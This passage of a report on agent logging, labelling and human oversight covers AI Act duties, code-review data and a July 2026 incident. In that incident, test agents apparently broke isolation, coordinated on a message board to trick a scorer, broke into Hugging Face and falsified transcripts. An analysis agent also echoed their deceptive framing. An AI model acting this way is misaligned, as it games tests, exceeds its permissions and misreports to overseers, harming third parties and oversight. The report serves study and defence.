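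Projects also ask for different details. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) classified 281 policies from popular open-source projects. Of the disclosures these policies required, 46% were descriptions of how contributors used AI, 32.8% were the name of the agent and 13% were the extent of use. One project in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) has contributors choose from "fully AI-generated", "mostly AI-generated" and "mostly human-written".

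Many open source projects have no policy on AI-assisted contributions. *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* (Carter, 2026) describes a survey in which 35% of projects had a policy permitting such contributions, 10% banned them, 23% were planning a policy, and 32% had no policy and no plans for one.

### How often contributors use the labels

*Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) searched for disclosures of AI use in 11 quantum computing projects and eight other scientific Python projects. In the median quantum project, 0.43% of requests to merge code in 2026 disclosed AI use, compared with 4.56% in the median project of the other group. All eight of the other projects ask for disclosure, but only three of the quantum projects do, so the gap may reflect differences in the rules more than differences in AI use. One person can also account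 for most of a project's disclosures. In one project, half of the year's commits disclosed AI use, and a single maintainer made 1,107 of those 1,145 commits.

Labels are more common where developers have set up coding agents, but far from universal. *A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations* (2026) found 148,519 commits marked as AI-co-authored across 4,738 repositories that contained configuration files for such tools, but 1,346 of the repositories (28%) had no such commits. *Visible Adoption, Untracked Contribution* (2026) found no trailers from coding agents in 23,065 commits by students on a prototyping course. Students who mentioned using AI did so in ordinary prose.

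Searching commit messages for the names of AI tools also produces false positives. In *The AI Attribution Paradox* (2025), 68% of 13,617 commits that mentioned an AI tool did not credit it with any of the work. For example, the message "add Copilot support" describes a software feature, regardless of who wrote the code.

All these figures are counts of labels that were not checked for accuracy. To measure accuracy, researchers would have to compare the labels with records of the sessions in which people and models wrote the code.

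### The dispute over labels

Jonathan Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, recalled two reasons for naming the model in a July message to the mailing list. If a copyright ruling went against one model, developers could find the commits the ruling might affect. They could also look for a model's work if it turned out to be prone to a certain kind of security flaw. He couldn't guess whether either use would ever matter. The shorter label, `Assisted-by: LLM`, serves neither purpose because it doesn't identify the model.

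Labels might also help reviewers decide where to spend their time. David Hildenbrand (2026) argued in the same discussion that how much a contributor used the model is much more relevant for this purpose. His example labels covered uses ranging from translating a commit message to producing a patch in which the model did everything and the contributor understood none of it. Another developer, whose reply appears with Corbet's patch for the shorter label, had taught his agent to list its tasks, as in `LLM [design, codegen, tests]`. In July, before the summit, the senior maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman said the tag was already useful for many patches in his areas.

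Linus Torvalds, who leads the Linux kernel project, argues that contributors should understand what they submit, whatever tools they use. Linux Stans reports that he sarcastically told Laurent Pinchart, a developer who wanted some form of disclosure, to stop using compilers. A sign-off identifies who is responsible for a patch, but it doesn't help anyone find other patches with the same flaw from the same model, so Torvalds' argument leaves the case for traceability largely unanswered.

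Low compliance is a stronger objection. Corbet counted 706 tagged commits, about 5%, in the first test release of version 7.2. By version 7.3 the share had doubled to about 10% (1,884 of 18,533 changes), but one maintainer at the summit guessed that roughly 90% of contributors used language models. If 90% of changes also involved a model, then about 89% of untagged changes did, and a reviewer could learn almost nothing from a missing tag. This is only a rough illustration, because the 90% is a guess about people rather than changes.

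Maintainers can't easily enforce the rule either. A contributor can deny having used a model, and one developer on the mailing list complained that the rule therefore penalises honest people. A reply pointed out that hiding it is also risky, because maintainers who distrust a contributor check their work more strictly or reject it. At least one maintainer was removing the tags before accepting patches, so the record was incomplete even when contributors had followed the rule.

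These objections are weaker inside a company whose agents commit code through its own harness. The harness can automatically add the model's name and a session link to every commit, so the label doesn't depend on anyone's honesty. The harness would still miss code that employees paste in from elsewhere, so the company shouldn't assume that unlabelled code is human-written.

### From the source code to the released file

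Even a well-labelled commit doesn't show that the program on the company's server came from that commit. Someone may have built it from a different version or replaced the file afterwards. Signed build provenance closes this gap. When the company's build service packages the script, it produces a statement like this:

```
file        deactivate-1.4.zip, SHA-256 91ac...
source      company repository, commit 3f9c
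built by    company build service, using release.yml
signature   build service
```

in-toto is a framework that includes a common format for signed statements about software, each of which refers to a file by its hash. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) specifies what a statement about a build should contain and sets levels of protection. At the first level, provenance merely has to exist. At the second, a hosted build service has to sign it, and at the third, the service must also keep the signing key away from the build's own steps. Otherwise, an agent that could edit those steps might sign a false statement.

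Before installing the file, the server can check its hash and signature and confirm that it was built from the expected source by the expected build service.

The build service's provenance doesn't show whether anyone reviewed commit 3f9c, or whether a person or a model wrote it, so it can be valid even for a script that ignores app logins. The company can have the reviewer sign a separate statement about the commit, which can also use in-toto's format. The statement would show that she approved this version of the code, but she may have missed the same mistake that the planning agent made.

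## What laws, standards and AI developers require

Whether the company has to log its agent's work depends mainly on what the accounts are for. The European Union's 2024 AI Act requires logs only from systems it classes as high-risk. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its purpose is listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes credit scoring, sorting job applications and deciding who gets public benefits. Closing a shop's dormant customer accounts isn't on the list, so the Act doesn't require the shop to log the 412 closures.

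If the accounts instead belonged to couriers who get their work through the company's app, the manager's instruction and the agent's script could be the same, but they would cut 412 people off from paid work. The agent would then probably be high-risk, because Annex III also covers systems that make decisions about ending working relationships.

### Which agents the AI Act covers

The EU AI Act distinguishes between a system's provider, who develops it or sells it under their own name, and its deployer, who uses it. Whether a system is high-risk depends on the purpose the provider intends, as shown by its instructions, contracts and advertising. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would classify a general-purpose agent as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude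 high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes them.

On this reading, many general office agents could be high-risk even if a customer uses them only to tidy up a shop's database. The guidelines are a draft for consultation and won't bind the courts, so this may change.

The company can also take on a provider's duties. If the company buys an agent sold only for routine office work and uses it to remove couriers, the company has changed the system's intended purpose and may count as the provider of a high-risk system.

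Having a colleague approve the list wouldn't help the company avoid this. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, human involvement doesn't affect classification under the draft guidelines, because it doesn't change what the system is for. Splitting the work between a planning agent and a database agent wouldn't help either. Another law firm, Gowling WLG, reads the guidelines as assessing connected agents as a whole. The Act does exempt some Annex III systems that don't materially influence decisions, but according to Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*, that is hard to argue for an agent that calls tools and acts on the results by itself.

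The Act covers only systems that infer from their input how to produce an output, and the Commission notes that much automated decision-making falls outside this definition. The saved script `deactivate.py` only compares dates, so if the company reruns it next year without a model, the Act probably doesn't require a log, even though the rerun could close the same couriers' accounts.

### Four articles on logs

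The logging duties for high-risk systems are spread over four articles:

| Article | Who has the duty | Duty | In the courier example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime | The harness logs each closure without anyone having to start the log |
| 13 | Provider | Where relevant, describe how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs | The manual explains that exit code 0 doesn't prove that an account was closed |
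| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | Logs on the agent vendor's servers |
| 26 | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | Logs on the company's own servers |

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires the logs to record events relevant to three purposes. The first is to identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, for example if the agent starts closing the accounts of couriers on sick leave. The second is to help the provider monitor the system after selling it, which might reveal the same mistake at several companies. The third is to help the deployer monitor its own use of the system.

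Article 12 specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include when each use started and ended, the database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. For every other high-risk system, the provider has to work out which events serve the three purposes. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* suggests engineering practices for this, including versioned datasets and an identifier for each run. These practices would also help a colleague repeat the work, but Article 12 doesn't mention them.

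Six months may be too short for dormant accounts. A courier who hasn't logged in for two years is unlikely to notice within six months that the company has closed her account. If the agent closed it on 1 October 2026 and she tried to log in the following May, the company could already have deleted the log. Article 19 of the Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also requires the period to suit the system's intended purpose, which is a good argument for keeping this agent's logs longer.

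### When the duties start

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start for Annex III systems on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems in regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028. The law cites late technical standards as one reason for its changes. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Earlier 2026 articles, including Help Net Security's, still give the old date.

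A system on the market before the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. An agent whose provider often replaces its model and tools might soon lose the exemption. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

Once the duties apply, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For companies just above the size limit for small and medium-sized businesses, the Omnibus caps fines at the lower of the two amounts.

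### The unfinished standards

Technical standards are meant to turn Article 12's purposes into specifications engineers can implement. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains how two of them fit together. The international standard ISO/IEC 24970 covers the technical side of AI logging. The European standard prEN 18229-1 builds on it and connects it to the Act. If the EU officially lists the European standard, companies that follow it can presume they meet the legal requirements it covers.

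ISO/IEC 24970 (ISO/IEC, 2025) was at the final-draft stage in June 2026, and its European version is planned for publication on 14 June 2027. *AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft of prEN 18229-1 from the European standards body CEN, went out for comment on 28 May 2026 and is planned for publication on 30 May 2027. If both are published on time, companies will have about six months to apply them before the first duties start.

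*EU AI Act* (2025), by the German engineering association VDE, describes an earlier draft of the international standard. The draft covers routine operation, automated monitoring and interventions by people. A log has to include errors, retries and any escalation to a person, so it would show, for example, that a script stopped at 415 accounts and ran again with a higher limit. The draft sets no fixed format, but an annex offers a sample data structure that companies can adapt. Two companies could therefore both follow the standard and still keep logs that the same program can't read.

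CEN's draft defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to use automatic logs to reconstruct a sufficient account of how the system was functioning. The account is sufficient if the provider or an authority can verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This helps an inspector who suspects that the company changed the agent, but it may not help the courier, because a log could show that the agent ran as designed without showing who approved closing her account.

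Two other parts of the draft would help her more. The draft counts an expected change that doesn't happen as an event, so a missing approval could be something to log. The draft also requires the provider to ask whether any harm it has identified is irreversible. If so, the company must keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and establish its cause, which could take much longer than six months.

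The requirements for protecting logs against alteration are also unsettled. Article 12 doesn't mention such protection. VDE's summary of the international draft includes secure backups and rules on who may read, write or delete logs, but access rules don't stop an administrator who is allowed to edit the logs from altering them. CEN's draft has a clause on log protection, but its wording isn't final. An unsigned log that agrees with the database's own records is still useful evidence. A Help Net Security article argues that logs have no value as evidence if someone could alter them undetected, but its author is building a product that signs logs. A signed log can still omit the cut-off date, so signing doesn't guarantee that a log satisfies the purpose of Article 12, though he expects any signed chain with a separately held key to do so.

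### The Singapore Consensus

An international group has agreed on a fuller description of what an agent's log should contain, though it has no legal force. The 2026 Singapore Consensus came out of a May meeting of AI developers, government institutes, academics and civil society groups, and more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed. Its companion report sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents. One of these, auditability, requires that authorised people be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during the run and afterwards.

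The companion report divides the work of logging among three parties. The agent's developer builds the logging, which should capture inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs and outcomes. The logs should also capture the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected and how the information it retrieved influenced its decisions. The developer also gives users a way to inspect what the agent did for them. The deployer adapts the logging to its own use, protects the logs against tampering and sets up alerts. If several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them has to keep their records consistent, even when the agents belong to different organisations.

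In the courier example, the vendor would make sure the log can hold the query and its result. The company would require an approval entry for every closure. If the company also runs the software that passes tasks from the planning agent to the database agent, it has to make sure runs 30 and 31 refer to each other. Otherwise, either agent's vendor could blame the other for the gap between the agents.

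Some items on the list are hard to achieve. For example, showing how a retrieved text influenced a decision requires counterfactual replay as well as a log. Making the deployer responsible for tamper-evidence is also a problem in a dispute, because the deployer may have a reason to change the log. For this reason, an outsider should hold a copy of the log's latest hash.

Article 12 of the AI Act requires automatic logs and a level of traceability that suits the system's purpose. It doesn't require tamper-evidence or a full reconstruction of the system's decisions. The companion report describes regulators as converging on audit trails that are automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct those decisions, which is only partly true of the Act. The report's findings are better described as exploratory, its own term, than as a common baseline.

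### What stockbrokers already have to record

Some financial rules are more specific. In the United States, Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 17a-3 has long required stockbrokers to keep a memorandum of every customer order. It must include the terms of the order, the account, the time the broker received the order, the time of entry and the price. It must also identify the employee responsible for the account and anyone else who entered or accepted the order for the customer.

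SEC Rule 17a-4 requires brokers to keep these memoranda for three years, and some other records for six. It also used to require them to store electronic records in a form that nobody could rewrite or erase. Since a 2022 amendment, they can instead keep an audit trail that records every change and deletion, when it happened and, where applicable, who made it. The trail must allow the broker to recreate the original record.

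Suppose the company is a stockbroker, and its agent sells a dormant customer's shares before closing her account. The rule requires the order memorandum whether a person, an ordinary program or an agent placed the order, so an investigator can find out what was sold, when and at what price. But the rule doesn't require a record of the model's version, the text it read or the instruction it received, so the memorandum may not show why the agent sold the shares.

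The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises US brokers, applies its existing rules to AI as it does to other technology. Its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report*, published in December 2025, warns that agents may act beyond what the user intended and that their many steps can make results hard to trace. FINRA suggests that brokers consider how to track agents' actions and decisions, how to monitor their access to systems, and where to involve a person. These suggestions create no new duties, so the fixed list of required fields still covers the order but not the steps the agent took to reach it.

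Under Article 19 of the AI Act, a bank that provides a high-risk AI system keeps the system's logs with the documentation that financial law already requires. The bank therefore doesn't need a separate archive for them, but this rule doesn't specify what the logs should contain.

### What developers tell their models

AI developers also publish instructions for how their models should behave and train the models on them, so an agent may follow these instructions even when its user has given no rule. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude tells it to keep its work legible to people, which may take active steps because Claude works so fast. During long tasks, Claude should look for ways to make its choices clear and reversible. It should take special care before a destructive action, since that is usually when it is most worthwhile to wait for a person's confirmation.

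Under the constitution, Claude should also be honest about what it did and didn't do, and about any mistakes. It should report unsafe behaviour by itself or another AI without waiting to be asked. If another agent passes on an approval that it had no authority to give, Claude should treat the message only as a report that approval was given, and check it where the consequences are serious. In the account example, the database agent shouldn't close anything just because the planning agent writes that the colleague has agreed.

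OpenAI's counterpart is the *Model Spec*. A 2025 revision added an agreed scope of autonomy, which covers the subgoals the agent may pursue, the side effects it may cause and when it must stop to ask. The agent should also limit its side effects and tell the user about them. If the manager had asked only for deactivations, an agent that follows this wouldn't e-mail 412 customers without checking with her first.

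Both documents express norms, which make certain behaviour more likely. A control in the harness works whatever the model decides, as long as the control itself has no bugs and the agent can't get around it. The two can serve the same aims:

| Aim | Norm for the model | Control in the harness |
|---|---|---|
| Legible work | Explain the plan and keep choices clear | Log every tool call with its arguments |
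| Limited side effects | Stay within the agreed scope | Issue a credential that works only for accounts on the approved list |
| Honest reporting | Say what was and wasn't done | Query the database after the update |

If a company runs an agent 200 times a year, and the agent lists the accounts before changing them in 99% of those runs, there is an 87% chance that it will skip the list at least once that year (1 − 0.99^200). The harness can prevent this by blocking the update until the agent has made the list. The Replit agent that deleted a database during a freeze had instructions to change nothing, but its credential let it delete data.

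Norms are still necessary because a control can check only what someone anticipated. For example, after the colleague has approved the list, the agent might notice that some couriers log in only through the app. Every control would still let the script run, since the list is approved and the count is within its limits. Only the agent would know about the problem, so the company depends on its willingness to stop and report it. The company should also make reporting easy and tell the agent when to report, since a reporting tool alone made no difference in Matter's tests.

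Neither document is evidence of what happened in a particular run. An auditor who reads that Claude should report its mistakes learns what Anthropic intends but still needs a record that the agent didn't write.

### Should the law specify the fields?

A company could meet a duty to keep logs and still be unable to reconstruct what its agent did. For example, its log of the courier run might record the time, the model's version, the tool's name and that no errors occurred, and the company might keep it for six months. The log would help the vendor spot crashes. But without the query, the list of accounts and the approval, nobody could tell from it why a particular courier lost her account. It is unsettled whether such a log satisfies Article 12, because the duties haven't started and no court has decided which events are "relevant".

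*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of this type are insufficient when people and AI systems work together. Many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised, and a list of tool calls may show none of these. The paper therefore proposes a minimum record of the interaction between people and the system. The proposal fits the courier case well if the planning agent again changed the meaning of "unused" when it passed on the task. The paper's reading of the law is less certain, because Article 12 explicitly requires the names of the people who checked a result only for biometric identification, which suggests that legislators chose not to require them elsewhere.

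The best argument for prescribing the fields in a log is that nobody can add a missing one later. A provider that chooses its own fields also has a reason to record little, because a detailed log can become evidence against it. Fixed fields would let an authority compare companies and let a courier's lawyer know what to ask for. The stockbrokers' rule shows that a list of required fields can work for a well-defined event.

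On the other hand, the AI Act covers systems as different as exam software and medical devices, and few record fields would suit them all. Technical details also change faster than laws. For example, OpenTelemetry renamed some of its AI fields within a few releases. A long compulsory list could also lead companies to copy more personal data than they need and to fill in fields without thinking.

These objections apply mostly to long technical lists. They are weaker against a short list of what to record when an agent's action changes a person's access to work, money or a service. For such actions, the law could require a record of who asked for the action, what changed, which rule or criterion the agent applied, and who, if anyone, approved the action. The standards could then define the record's format, which could be updated as the technology changes.

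An authority could also test the logs by picking ten closures at random and asking someone who wasn't involved to explain each one from the logs alone. If that person couldn't tell which cut-off date the agent used or who approved the list, the company would have to improve its logs, however many fields they contain.

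## What records and scripts do for human oversight

The argument that records and scripts help people oversee agents has four premises:

1. People can correct an agent's work only if they can find out what it did.
2. Records and scripts let them find out.
3. Someone examines the records and scripts.
4. The findings arrive while correction is still possible.

Pinned environments, detailed logs and protected storage help people find out what an agent did, but they don't ensure that anyone reads the log before any damage becomes permanent. Whoever finds a mistake also needs the power to act on it.

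### Correcting an agent without a record

The first premise is slightly too strong. The manager can restore the previous night's backup without knowing which accounts the agent closed, and she can cancel the agent's credential without knowing how it was used. But restoring the backup also discards every order and sign-up since then. With a list of the 412 accounts and their old statuses, she can reopen the wrongly closed ones and leave everything else alone. She also has to learn that something is wrong, and the record may be the only sign if the agent has reported success and no customer has complained yet.

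Limits on what an agent can do work even without a record. For example, an agent that can't reach the mail server can't e-mail customers. A company that can set up only limits or records should probably start with limits, because they don't depend on anyone reading a log.

A list of an agent's actions isn't enough to correct the agent itself. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that a harmful action alone doesn't show that a model knowingly worked against its developer, because the model may have had a benign reason. Researchers who have investigated worrying behaviour, work the post calls model forensics, have mostly found benign explanations. For example, if an agent closed app users' accounts because a planning agent had reworded the instruction, retraining the model to be more honest wouldn't address the cause.

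### How long a record takes to read

A script gives the reviewer less to read than a transcript does. A run with 50 model calls might leave a transcript of 100,000 tokens, or about 75,000 words, which takes five hours to read at 250 words a minute. If a company runs the agent 200 times a year, reading every transcript would take 1,000 hours, about half of one person's working year.

Nobody will read the full records of routine work, so a reviewer has to skim, sample or use software to search the text. A company's records could therefore be complete and accurate while most of its agent's work goes unexamined.

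### Code review under pressure

The best evidence on whether people keep up with AI output comes from code review, where software records who looked at each change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI tools to double the number of merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a set of changes that a developer submits for others to review, and it is merged when the changes are added to the code.

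| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that a person approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its early-2025 level. More developers were also submitting code, so total pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

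The total amount of reviewing increased, which the shares alone don't show. The company had 310 pull requests after the change for every 100 before it. If the shares in the table apply to those totals, the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to 65, but the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to 99.

The company saw no obvious drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and the share that developers merged gradually declined from 91% to 85%. Perhaps the missing reviews would have caught few serious faults, or the automated reviewers caught them instead. The researchers conclude only that quality didn't suddenly collapse, because these measures miss incidents, undiscovered defects and code that is hard to maintain. A script that closed app users' accounts wouldn't show up in them until a customer complained and someone reversed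 the change.

Reviewers did not approve AI-written code more readily than other code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as the others to get a human review. They also got about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge once a person had started reviewing them. The fall in review therefore probably came more from volume than from blind trust in AI. The study covered one company with an unlimited budget for AI tools, so the pattern may differ elsewhere.

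Open-source projects can review code even less. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written with AI closed without an explicit review. About two thirds came from contributors with no ownership of the code, and projects approved work from low-ownership contributors faster and with less scrutiny than work from core members. For pull requests written without AI, the pattern was reversed. Newcomers may use AI for smaller and safer changes, which would explain some of the difference.

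Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, looked at leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026. Output rose while human review comments per line of code fell, and the rate was far lower for accounts belonging to automated fleets. This is weaker evidence than the company study, because comments per line also fall when reviewers leave the same number of comments on longer changes.

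### What an approval is worth

Many harnesses ask the user to approve individual tool calls. A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users have stopped paying attention. If 98 of every 100 requests are harmless, a careful user and one who approves nearly everything out of habit will both approve about 98 of those, and they will differ only on the two harmful requests.

A company can measure how often the colleague catches mistakes by planting some. For example, it could add an account that someone used yesterday to the list she has to approve, in a test where approval changes nothing. If she catches three planted mistakes out of ten, her true detection rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the company needs many more than ten tests for a good estimate. Bodkin and colleagues describe a related proposal called oversight red-teaming, in which an organisation directs an AI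 to sabotage research and checks whether its oversight systems notice.

A person might miss a planted mistake because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or because she no longer understands the code well enough to see it. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) with developers who were learning a new programming library. Using AI impaired the developers' understanding, code reading and debugging, and on average it didn't save them significant time. Because they were learning something new, the experiments don't show that experienced reviewers lose skills they already have. But a company that trains its next reviewers with AI may find that they are worse at checking an agent's work.

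In an experiment by Mosier and colleagues (1996), also cited by Bodkin and colleagues, people who saw themselves as accountable for a decision checked more and showed less automation bias. A log that names the approver may therefore make the approval more careful as well as document it. The effect would depend on the colleague believing that someone will later ask her about the list.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

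In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Both companies had extensive records, which makes this a hard case for the argument that records help human oversight.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. Its developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into in the required way. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI had intended the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on a shared message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them.

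According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff used more than 17,000 events from the company's own logs to reconstruct the timeline, list the passwords and keys the attackers had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. They could then replace the stolen credentials and rebuild the affected machines. But when the company published its account on 16 July, it didn't know which model had powered the attack. Its logs covered what the attackers did on its machines, but not the instructions they had received elsewhere.

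OpenAI's records filled much of that gap. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning text, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. From these they established three things that Hugging Face could not see from its side: that about 95% of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol; how the agents divided up the work; and that agents recognised the attack as outside their task and joined in anyway.

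To test whether their records were complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but that gaps within individual transcripts reduced the recorded share to a little over 90%. The main collection also left out some messages that agents exchanged by other routes. Agents had falsified parts of at least 96 transcripts, although the cases the investigators found were small tests.

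OpenAI controlled access to all this material. It set the dates the investigation could cover and agreed on seven questions with the investigators. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its response and how training had produced the behaviour. The investigators couldn't run the internal model, which OpenAI had deactivated, so they couldn't use counterfactual replay to test what had caused the model's choices.

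The first set contained about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out that this was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a broader set of 1,196 transcripts, which partly overlapped with the first. The investigators say the additional visits substantially deepened their understanding and led them to revise the report. Similarly, if the company gave an auditor of the account closures only the entries about one customer, he couldn't tell whether the agent had made the same mistake with others.

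### Using AI to read the logs

People could not have read the 1,300 OpenAI transcripts in the time available, because many contained several million tokens. If the average was two million, the transcripts held about two billion words in total, which would take one person around 65 working years to read.

Wijk and colleagues therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. They spent about $400,000 in API credits, or roughly $300 per transcript, which OpenAI provided for free. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis in six working days.

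The investigators found this analysis unreliable. One analysis agent left out a large amount of data when it prepared a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they studied. When an attacking agent gave a malicious change a harmless-sounding description, the analysis agent's write-up didn't make clear that the description was deceptive. A second analysis agent then suggested that the first might have overstated the concern.

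There was also a conflict of interest, since GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack. The investigators saw no specific case of it lying to them but couldn't rule this out. Using a model from another developer would reduce this risk, though that model might make similar mistakes of judgement.

Hugging Face had a better experience and says AI analysis of its log took hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked requests containing real attack commands, so it ran GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials inside the company. Hugging Face doesn't report how often the model was wrong, so the two accounts aren't directly comparable. The tasks also differed, since a person can check whether an attacker used a particular key by looking up one log entry, but has to read a lot of context to check a claim about why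 hundreds of agents cooperated.

For the account run, this suggests having the model extract facts that someone can verify, such as every call that changed an account, with its log entry number. This is safer than asking the model whether the agent behaved well and accepting the answer.

### Whether the findings came in time

The dates below come from the two published accounts:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
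|---|---|
| May | Agents in training are already using unsanctioned message boards |
| 26 June | According to OpenAI, a model gains administrator access to an internal system for the first time |
| 8 July | Agents set up the main message board |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes its disclosure |
| 20 July | OpenAI copies the contents of the message board |
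| 29 July | The outside investigators arrive |
| 26 August | They publish their report |

Evidence of a problem existed weeks before the attack. Even on the main board, agents spent more than two days discussing how to cheat before they got into Hugging Face. Someone who read those messages on 9 July could have stopped the runs. Agents also kept compromising OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

Wijk and colleagues don't say when OpenAI's staff first noticed the earlier signs or how they responded, because the investigation didn't cover this. So it is unclear whether nobody looked at the records or someone looked and underestimated what they saw. More monitoring would help in the first case, but not necessarily in the second.

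Findings that come too late to prevent one incident may still help prevent the next. Hugging Face closed the weaknesses the agents had used, and OpenAI now knows that this kind of test can lead agents to cooperate in unwanted ways. In the account example, reviewers could still reopen accounts and correct the script next month, but they couldn't take back 412 e-mails or restore the income a courier lost while locked out of the app that month.

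### Ways of dividing up the work

People can't examine everything, so a company has to choose what they review. Approval before an action makes most sense when nobody can undo the action. The colleague would approve the e-mail to 412 customers but not each database query. The evidence for this is mostly indirect. One look at an up-to-date plan could have prevented the deletion of Alexey Grigorev's course platform, and the doubling of silent approvals in the company study suggests that approvals lose their value when there are too many. People are more likely to consider a request carefully if they get one per run rather than fifty.

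For large changes that staff can reverse, reviewing a script takes less work than reviewing each action because there is less to read. Past incidents also support this. The main weakness is that colleagues can check a script carefully but never look at the values someone passes to it, as happened when Atlassian deleted 883 customer sites.

Sampling can cover the rest. Suppose the company has 200 runs a year and time to review 20. If a fault affects ten runs, a random sample has a 66% chance of including at least one of them. If it affects one run, the chance is 10%. The company can improve on this by always reviewing the riskiest runs. If ten runs change more than 100 accounts each, it can review all ten and pick another ten at random from the remaining 190. This works only if the company recognises which runs are risky. It might, for example, rate agents in an isolated test as low risk because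 it trusts the isolation.

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which test people rather than code. An independent auditor samples a piece of AI research work and questions the people responsible, who have to explain it without help from an AI. They must understand its design and behaviour thoroughly and know its results well, but they don't have to explain the inner workings of a model that nobody in the field understands. If they fail, they must stop developing that work until they can explain it, and repeated failures can lead to releases being withdrawn.

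An auditor could do the same with the account script by asking the colleague why it leaves open 37 accounts that have no login date. If she doesn't know, her approval provided little protection. The proposal addresses a real problem, because a logged approval doesn't show whether the person understood what she approved. But Bodkin and colleagues haven't yet shown that the audits reduce mistakes, and people may learn to prepare for the interview instead of the work.

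Automated monitoring is the only design here that can examine every action as it happens. Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, first detected the intrusion. The attack spread over a weekend, when an alert left unread until Monday would have helped little. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day. OpenAI also uses automated monitoring during training, and its *How we measure alignment* says that flags for unwanted behaviour feed into investigations and decisions about whether to continue.

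False alarms limit how much a monitor can pass on to people. The Aegis checkpoint wrongly flagged 1.2% of harmless calls in its developers' test. At that rate, a company with 10,000 tool calls a day would get about 120 false alarms, and the people handling them would soon face the same pressure as the code reviewers. The company could have the monitor pause only irreversible actions and save other alerts for a daily review.

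### Access for outside investigators

All these arrangements leave the company in charge of examining itself. An outsider has less reason to overlook a problem, but depends on the company for access. The terms vary widely:

- METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July and August 2026: three people spent six days on site and used data that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI could redact any non-public information.
- METR's review of part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report: Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted their review but did neither.
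- METR's later agreement with Anthropic: six researchers get company laptops and internal tools roughly like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which cites TechCrunch, Anthropic can't block publication and can request redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data.
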